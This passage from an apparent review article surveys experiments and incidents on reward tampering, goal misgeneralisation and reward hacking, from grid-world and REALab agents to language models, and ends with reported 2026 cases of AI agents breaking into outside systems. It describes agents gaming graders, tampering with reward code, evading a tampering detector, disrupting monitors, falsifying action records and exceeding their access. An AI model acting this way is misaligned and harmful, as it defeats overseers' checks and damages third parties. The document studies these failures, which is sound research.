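Aslanides presents this as an illustration, since going to the tile is almost by definition the best way to maximise reward. The result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's argument about what a reward-maximiser does with a delusion box. But the agent headed for the tile before ever standing on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The demonstration doesn't show how an agent would discover such an opportunity.

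*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used the same software to test agents that learn by trial and error. Some tiles in the grid gave true reward, while others, the corrupt tiles, only made the agent observe a high reward. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, spent almost all its time on a corrupt tile. In one setup, its observed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward 0.009. A quantilising agent, which chooses at random among good options, observed about as much reward and received far more true reward, although its results varied more. This supports quantilisation, at least where some of the high-scoring options give high true reward.

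Everitt and Hutter also simulated their value reinforcement learner, which treats reward as evidence about its goal and takes only actions that pass a consistency test. The simulation had 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could be working, reversed, or stuck at either the lowest reward of −3 or the highest of 3. Each agent chose once and could pick any state.

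The reward-maximiser always picked a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed the value learner's test, so it picked one of those. This confirms the theorem in a case built to satisfy its assumptions. To help the value learner infer the probability of each of ten candidate utility functions, the experimenters gave it two well-chosen states in which they knew the sensor worked. Everitt and Hutter left open what happens over a series of choices, or when no combination of the candidates fits the agent's predictions.

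An agent that learns its goal from people can also influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent on a 4×3 grid can ask either parent what it should do. Its father is one square away, and its mother is two squares away in the other direction. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money if its goal is to be a banker, and a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope if its goal is to be a doctor. The example illustrates how an agent that can influence the answer may learn the wrong goal, ask when it already knows the answer, or refuse to learn.

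### Rewards stored in movable blocks

A special tile makes tampering a single, clearly marked action. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built a more natural arrangement. The agent moves around a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes its feedback, and it can push, carry or throw those blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings. The simulator records the true score separately.

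*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with two methods based on approval. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent can open by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. In the approval methods, a supervisor scores each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be, so the agent can choose the action with the highest score without looking ahead.

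In the second of these methods, decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks the supervisor about another, drawn separately from the same policy. Suppose the agent in the apricot room is equally likely to place an apricot, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which scores 0 but adds 5 to the score the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for the apricot and 5 for the button, so it learns to press the button. If it asks about a separate action, the button adds 5 half the time, whichever action it asked about. The average scores are then 3.5 for the apricot and 2.5 for the button, so the agent learns to place apricots.

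Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training. If $k$ is the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's score for it in situation $s$, and $c$ is the amount that tampering adds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The average update is the same as it would be without tampering. The $c$ term cancels because adding the same amount to every score does not favour any action over another.

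The proof fails if tampering raises the scores for tampering more than the scores for other actions. If the button added 5 only to scores for pressing the button, the average score for pressing would be 5 times the probability that the agent presses it. This is more than the apricot's score of 1 if the agent presses the button over 20% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work when such actions are rare enough.

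They counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
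| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received the true reward directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this baseline. The approval agents without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when collecting apples brought them close enough, as the theory predicts for an agent that doesn't plan ahead.

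The detector was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained to recognise tampering. When it was more than 50% confident that the agent was tampering, it reduced the agent's reward and ended the episode. When tested on a separate agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, this agent tampered without setting off the detector. A detector that catches all of one agent's tampering may therefore fail against another agent that gains by evading it.

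Most agents had only two training runs, and the tampering rate for ordinary reinforcement learning varied by about 20 points across three runs. A more basic limitation is that the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. The experiment therefore shows only that decoupling can protect good feedback when the supervisor already knows which actions are best.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the ordinary agent's goal. The agent came across the blocks by trial and error, and training reinforced moving them because high readings followed. Turner's account of reward as reinforcement predicts the same behaviour as the view that the agent was seeking reward.

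### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted supervisors

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, developed the approval method further. In MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent considers only the immediate score, and the supervisor judges how useful each action will be later. One test takes place on a small grid where a camera monitors the agent. The designers want the agent to score with one box, but it can score twice if it blocks the camera first.

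Blocking the camera increases the agent's reward only at a later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so training gives it no reason to block the camera, even if the supervisor wouldn't recognise this as tampering. In the experiment, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent didn't.

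The method doesn't prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step, and it can fail if the supervisor bases approval on what actually happened. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think the risks are still limited.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compared less reliable supervisors with the original experiment's released data. In that data, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. MONA with exact approval never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned model, the best version also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This doesn't show that imperfect approval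 is safe, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and may not have had time to learn the hack.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct and nobody tampers with anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end.

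When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a small advantage of this kind may only reflect skill at staying alive and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

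- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

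The coin agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that predicted its future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when the coin was missing. To test whether the actor had learned the same goal, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic assigned a higher value to stopping at it. The two parts had learned different proxies, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

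The result supports the view that training can produce goals other than reward. Running to the right is also a goal about the state of the game, so the agent had a goal about its world that nobody chose. But the agent had no means of tampering and probably no concept of reward, so the result can't show what a system that understood its own training would learn.

### How much variety is enough

The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent was harder to correct. It kept going to the corner unless the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

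Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent may still learn a proxy goal when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the most an agent can score in any maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops when the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible may therefore produce this agent. In their experiments, ordinary training needed the proxy and the intended goal to differ in about 10% of levels in two games, and about 1% in a third.

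Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning the shortfall from the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

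The method depends on estimating regret well. The strongest version was given the best possible score for each level and could make altered copies of difficult levels. The agent it trained learned the intended goal even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. A version that estimated the best score from past attempts did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely scored highly in the levels that mattered.

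Both versions also need a correct reward in the rare levels. In the apricot room, training on wax apricots helps only if the person with the button can recognise them.

The agent in *CoinRun* learned the intended goal without receiving any reward information in the new levels. However, it could keep learning in those levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues tested their agents on a kind of level the agents had never seen.

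### Goals set in a learned model

The coin agent had no built-in planner, so it doesn't test proposals such as Hibbard's. Some recent agents do plan towards a state in a learned model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained planners for agents that see only images. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a world model predicts how each action will change that state. The designer supplies a goal, which the network also converts into a latent state, and the agent looks for actions that will lead to it.

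To compare plans that fall short of the goal, the agent needs a measure of how close each one gets. Sommer and Schilling prove that a model's predictive accuracy doesn't determine this measure. Stretching the latent space changes the distances without affecting the predictions, so two equally accurate models can differ in which of two goals is closer.

They also show that the choice of distance measure affects how often the agent reaches its goal. In one task, the agent had to go through a doorway to reach a point in another room. When the goal was 100 steps away, a standard planner that minimised straight-line distance in the latent space succeeded 13% of the time. The same planner succeeded 73% of the time when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. Sommer and Schilling's own planner, which also learns how to improve its plans, succeeded 99% of the time.

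These agents have goals in a learned model, but the goals are still based on observations because each latent state comes from an image. A photograph that exactly reproduced the target view would produce the target latent state, whereas Hibbard's agent could recognise the photograph as a fake. Sommer and Schilling measured task success and the amount of planning required, but did not test whether an agent would fool its camera.

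### Predictions still without a test

None of these experiments tested Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction that an advanced agent would deliberately test where its reward comes from. The AIXIjs agent already knew about the tile, and the REALab agents found out about the blocks by moving them. The agents also had no operators to deceive, so the experiments did not test the prediction that a capable agent would behave well until nobody could stop it. Nor did they test Turner's prediction that an agent with enough foresight would avoid rewards that might change its goals.

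None of these studies trained an agent with Hibbard's kind of utility function and gave it a chance to fake its observations. A direct test would give two agents the same learned model and the same camera to tamper with. One would pursue the picture of an apple, and the other would pursue the apple that its model inferred from everything it had seen and done.

The REALab agent with a secure reward is the closest to the second agent. It collected apples and mostly left the blocks alone. The simulator calculated its reward by counting apples directly from the true state, without a camera. A designer in the real apricot room has only sensors and people to rely on, and the agent may be able to fool both.

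## Experiments with language models

Unlike the agents in these simulations, language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, and they often have information about a task that the grader lacks. Researchers can therefore test whether training on an imperfect measure leads a model to pursue the measure itself. They can also try to extract the model's information about the true state, which developers might then use as the target.

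### The measure or the task

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to game its tasks in mild ways would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattering the user and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had never been trained to do so.

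Less drastic gaming is common in ordinary models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one article's file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format. The model games the task if it invents a summary without mentioning that the file is empty. Every frontier model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings.

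They also compared four pairs of models, each made up of an earlier version and a later one given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks, where much of this training takes place, and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier versions had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The rates also aren't enough to identify a motive. Training could have reinforced particular tricks or made the models attend to whatever the grader rewards.

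Højmark and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents set the leadership against the grader because a model that followed the grader might otherwise have done so only because it assumed everyone else wanted the same thing.

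In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early in a reinforcement-learning run and the other late, broke the promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

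The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though, according to the documents, the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour, like its bad behaviour, therefore depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards pursuing the measure. However, these versions had received no safety training, and the effect was weaker in some other coding tests.

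Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

### What cheating leads to

The same method also measured the effect of training a model to cheat. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader far more after Redwood Research trained it to cheat on tests, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

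The best-known experiment on the wider effects of cheating is reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating.

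When a sentence in the training prompt permitted cheating, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour in the later tests fell by 75% to 90%. If reward had taught the model to maximise reward, that sentence shouldn't have made so much difference. The result better fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever considerations led to the rewarded action. On this account, a model may learn to disregard rules if it cheats against them, but to do what the prompt allows if it cheats with permission.

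It is still uncertain how general this is. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and public training tools. The models generally learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the prompted runs with the most misbehaviour, the average rate across the tests was between 4% and 6.4%. For models that learned about cheating from documents and then cheated in training, the average rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%.

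Most of the increase came from two tests, in which the model could disrupt a monitor or shift blame onto a colleague. One model blamed the colleague 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so part of the effect may come from reading about cheating.

Permission didn't clearly help either. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with one small model, and the permissive ones produced the most misbehaviour on those two tests. They had no access to Anthropic's models or full training process, so they couldn't tell which difference between the experiments explained the different results.

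Anthropic later ran a much larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a model as large as its Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model took unauthorised actions against outside systems to obtain answers, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never attacked outside systems.

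The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. The model is closer than any other language model so far to the theoretical reward-maximiser, but it lacks the long horizon that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument depends on.

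The short horizon may be less reassuring as tasks get longer. It is also hard to confirm because, according to Qi and colleagues, ordinary alignment tests barely show that anything is wrong with this model.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026) tested whether models can pick up cheating from one another without any training, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, all running on released models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench*, where one of each problem's tests expects a wrong answer, so an agent can pass them all only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required the agent to stop and report any task it couldn't complete as specified.

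In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted until an audit reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
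| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when the sentence was absent.

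Cheating could carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

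Some of this behaviour looks like pursuit of the measure, since agents cheated more when they learned what the system accepted. But a pure reward-maximiser would behave differently. It would cheat every time it knew what the system accepted, without needing an example, because honest code always fails the faulty test. It would also avoid a method that had just got a teammate penalised, but 68% of agents copied it.

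Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and the reasoning of agents that cited earlier acceptance. They may also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats. The effect of warnings from honest teammates also depended on the record. After a warning about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

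Both explanations fit an agent that takes cues about acceptable behaviour from its surroundings. An agent with a firm goal, whether to get the code accepted or to solve the problem as the user intended, should have been less easily swayed. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the second kind of agent, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiments cover a narrow range of situations. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

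### Recognising a false measurement

A model that games its grader may still represent what really happened. A reporter trained to reveal that information could instead become a human simulator, which answers with what people would believe happened. Experiments therefore need cases in which the measurements are false but the experimenter knows the truth.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four collections of cases in which measurements can be tampered with. In the simplest, a short computer program puts a diamond in a vault, a robber and a protector act, and three measurements then check whether the diamond is still there. Sometimes the diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate that it is present, for example because the program replaced it with a rock of the same hardness, which passes one measurement, and altered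 the other two readings.

Researchers developing a detector get a trusted set of examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some are false and the researchers don't know which. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the truth.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One method looks for signs of tampering in examples where the measurements disagree. In the apricot room, a photograph might fool the camera but not a scale under the plate. A detector that learned from such failed attempts might recognise an attempt that fools both.

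This method and three others beat simple baselines on the diamonds. On a collection of stories about an AI system with a profit target, looking for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. Some simpler detectors trained only on trusted examples scored below 0.5 on these stories, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On a collection of computer functions that passed their tests but might be wrong, no method did nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers.

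The results are mixed in the case that matters most for a goal about the world. Looking for failed tampering also works only if some attempts fail, so it would not detect an agent that tampered only when sure of success.

### Models that know the right answer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports stronger results in an easier setting. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

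They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, using only Alice's questions, where the model's answers were right. On Bob's questions, the best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In the second case, the average AUROC was 0.53 for Bob's mistaken answers and 0.87 for the truth, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79.

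The probes worked best on the network's middle layers, where the signal for the answer it would give was weaker than in later layers. This shows that a model can represent the truth while saying something else, and that a probe can sometimes find that truth without any examples of falsehood. But Mallen and colleagues had trained each model to give Alice the right answers, so they knew it could compute them.

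Later work found that probes can fail badly when a model starts to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes for deception had scored between 0.96 and 0.999 in earlier tests, but one probe's score fell to 0.26 after a model went through reinforcement learning. That training did not reward the model for fooling the probe.

A score below 0.5 means the probe was usually wrong, which is worse than guessing. Suppose a probe is trained on a model that always reports honestly whether an apricot is on the plate. In every example, "there is an apricot" and "the answer I am supposed to give is yes" are either both true or both false, so the probe may learn to detect the second. If someone later instructs the model to lie, one statement is true when the other is false, and such a probe labels the lie as true.

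A model trained to answer falsely may still represent the truth internally. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples, with a code for the answers that changed at random. The probes reached a perfect score, even on a model that had been trained with reward and answered falsely every time in the test. However, the truth in this experiment was a single secret bit. The probes also needed correct labels for the deceptive examples, which a designer would not have if the agent made undetectable wax apricots.

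Other results suggest that a probe has to be trained on the right kind of case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four. They did poorly when the model told users what they wanted to hear, and when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the instructions.

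*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes similar findings from models after reinforcement learning. A task-specific probe refitted after training could still separate cheating code from honest code, while general deception probes did much worse. In the paper's own experiments, a probe fitted before training kept working even on models that now gave the same verdict every time. Reinforcement learning can therefore change what a model reports without erasing the information needed for a truthful report.

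### Making the model's knowledge the target

The probes described so far only read the model. To replace the reward, a probe has to keep working while training pushes the model towards high scores on it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes using probes on a model's internal features to reward correcting or avoiding invented facts, and reports that these rewards are an efficient alternative to an outside evaluator. The approach is promising because a model's features can reflect its uncertainty, but the experiments didn't involve falsified measurements.

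Developers can also keep the original reward and use a probe to filter it. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways of doing this on coding tasks where a model can cheat. One penalises any attempt that a monitor flags as cheating, and the other leaves flagged attempts out of training. With a perfectly accurate monitor, both prevented cheating without making the model worse at coding. Less accurate monitors still reduced cheating, but some models learned to exploit the monitors' flaws.

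Leaving flagged attempts out of training doesn't solve this. Suppose that 40 honest attempts and 20 cheats earn reward, and a probe catches 18 of the cheats. Training then uses the remaining 42 attempts, including two cheats of a kind the probe can't recognise, which makes that kind of cheat more likely. The tampering detector in REALab failed for a similar reason.

A goal defined by a probe's reading or a reporter's answer concerns the real apricot only as long as the underlying internal state keeps tracking the apricot. Training on the probe's output does not directly reinforce that tracking.

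Another option is to train the model to be honest and then ask it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested this on models that withhold or misstate information because of censorship, not because a researcher taught them to lie. Asking the same model to judge its own answer already detected falsehoods well. General honesty training improved on this slightly for one model and not at all for another. Such training also inherits any mistakes people make in recognising honest answers.

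### What deliberately built liars can show

Most of these experiments use models that researchers have trained or prompted to misbehave, which gives them a known answer to test against. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. If a method failed even on a model like this, researchers would have little reason to trust it on one whose secrets they didn't know.

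Success in detecting lies is harder to interpret. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on 13 trained models that discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. The paper excludes one model that didn't lie consistently enough. Such models are convenient for an experiment, but an ordinary model might deceive only occasionally, or mislead people without representing what it was doing as a lie. None of the models tested was trained to evade the detectors.

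A deception detector can work only if deception leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the extreme counterexample of a model that only looks up stored replies, including misleading ones, and so has no internal process of lying for a probe to find. Real language models aren't like this, but training one to lie may create a clear internal signal that would be weaker or absent in a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

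Experiments that deliberately train a model are better evidence about what causes misbehaviour than tests of released models. Comparing Anthropic's model before and after training on hackable tasks shows that this training was enough to make that model misbehave, though not how often an ordinary training run would have the same result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models that developers had already released, so their results are better evidence about how common cheating is.

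Mallen and colleagues point out that experiments aren't practical on questions that human experts struggle to answer, because nobody would have the true answers needed to score a probe. They used easy and hard questions with known answers as a substitute. Better test models wouldn't remove this limit. None of these experiments could test an agent that made a wax apricot no person could detect.

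## Incidents involving frontier AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Unlike controlled studies of reward hacking, these accidents were not designed to reveal what the agents were aiming at. But the agents worked for hours or days on hard tasks, and investigators could read their written reasoning and sometimes rerun important moments with one detail changed.

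An agent that breaks into a system during a test may want a high score, may want to complete the assigned task regardless of what else it damages, or may be repeating habits that training reinforced. Suppose an agent in the apricot room finds no fruit there and takes an apricot from a neighbour's kitchen. The same three explanations apply, and each predicts that different information would change the agent's behaviour.

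| Reading | What should change the agent's behaviour | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the score | News about what the grader accepts | Whether a real apricot reaches the plate |
| It wants the task done | News about whether the plan will put an apricot on the plate | How the grader works |
| It follows habits | A cue that went with different behaviour in training | News about the score or the plate |

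### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, though they didn't intend this. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They reached its production systems and copied private code.

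Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. So they tried to swap the target for an easier one, falsify the record of their actions and interfere with the grading. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about the scorer.

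This is hard to explain if the agents wanted to exploit the assigned program. Substituting an easier program would pass the check but defeat its purpose. A false belief about the grader shaped days of work, much as invented documents about a grader changed o3's behaviour in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. But there was no comparison group of agents that believed the scorer looked only at the flag.

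An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and classified this as the main motive of about 60%. For about 30%, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts, which could serve either the score or the task. When the agents attempted concealment, they mostly aimed to deceive automated checks and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people, which also supports the reading that they were pursuing the score.

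However, the agents were more generous than an agent that wanted only its own score would have been. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that put their own runs at risk. In one series of experiments, agents arranged for others to receive information about the scoring process after they themselves had submitted their work and stopped running. This resembles Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction that an agent would test where its reward comes from, except that their agent runs the test to earn more reward later. Some of the agents that volunteered expected to fail anyway, so they were risking little. The agent that first proposed these experiments dropped its own when it judged the risk to its score too high.

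The agents may have cooperated out of habit. According to OpenAI, the main model involved, an internal research prototype, was trained while agents were already using an improvised message board. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, when they were given training tasks that were accidentally impossible and lacked files they needed. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases.

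The agents also seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. A careful score-maximiser should have worried about this. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

The evidence best fits agents that pursued the score using habits they had learned in training, including a habit of helping one another. Pursuing the score may itself have been a habit in a broader sense. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure the models' abilities rather than train them, so any desire to pass must have come from earlier training.

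### The private grading code

In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* gives the same date for a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that involved another internal model.

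This incident comes closer to reward tampering, because the agents reached part of the system that assessed them. An agent that only wants the task done should have less interest in grading code, which shows how to pass. But an agent with unclear instructions might read the code to work out the task, and might change a setting to fix a broken test. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the agents then used the code to do the work properly or to produce something that merely passed.

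Outside investigators could not settle whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to do the task or to pass the evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine events only up to 13 July. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, which fits either motive.

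### Models that explained away the evidence

The score and the task are harder to separate in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database.
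- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable.

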